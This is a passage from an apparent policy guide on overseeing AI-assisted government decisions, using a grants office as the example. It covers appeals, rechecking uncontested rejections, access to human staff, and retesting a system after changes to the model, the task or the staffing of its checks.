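Reviewers and sample checks will miss some errors that the affected person would spot immediately. For example, a charity knows that it attached its budget form. But Green argued that appeals after the fact protect few people. If the grants office wrongly rejects 40 eligible charities a year and a quarter of them appeal, 30 lose their chance at a grant even if every appeal succeeds.

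A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the decisions are right, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed. The office should recheck a random sample of rejections that charities didn't contest, and compare the error rate with the one it finds on appeal.

Whoever hears an appeal should start from the application, without seeing the system's reasons or the first reviewer's notes. When an appeal succeeds, the office should search for other cases with the same fault and correct them without waiting for those charities to complain. For example, if the system overlooked a budget form because it was a scanned image, the office should recheck every application with scanned images.

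People should also be able to reach a human before anything goes wrong. Patients in Utah's pilots can ask for one at any point without giving a reason, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. An office can accidentally undo this protection if it judges its chatbot or pays its vendor by the share of questions answered without staff, because that rewards keeping people away from staff who could help them.

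### When to sort the task again

The results that justify using a system come from a particular model doing a particular task, with particular people checking its work. If any of these changes, the results may no longer hold.

**The model changes.** The vendor may release a new version, or the office may rewrite its instructions or give the agent another tool. Staff can rerun the original test with its answer key and read only the cases where the new version gives a different result. If 30 of 400 cases differ, reading them takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. This won't reveal errors that both versions share, but the office already knows about those from the first test. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates so that the office knows when to retest. After adding a permission, the office should also rate the worst possible harm again.

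**The task changes.** New eligibility rules can make half the answer key wrong. A larger grant program makes a wrong rejection more harmful, and a shorter application period leaves less time to reverse it. Nolla's medical adviser hopes to lower the minimum age from 18 to 13 eventually. Although the software might be identical, its record with adults would be little evidence of how well it treats teenagers. Under the agreement, the company can't make such a change by itself, because all the parties must sign amendments to its proposal.

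**The checks change.** This is the easiest change to overlook because the system looks the same as before. If the grants office loses one of its two reviewers, the other might spend two minutes on each answer instead of five and catch 40% of the planted errors instead of 70%. Checking deadlines and costs would then leave about $406,000 of harm a year instead of $260,000. The manager should repeat the planted-error test soon after any staff cut and ask again whether the office can still stop a harmful mistake at a cost it will keep paying.
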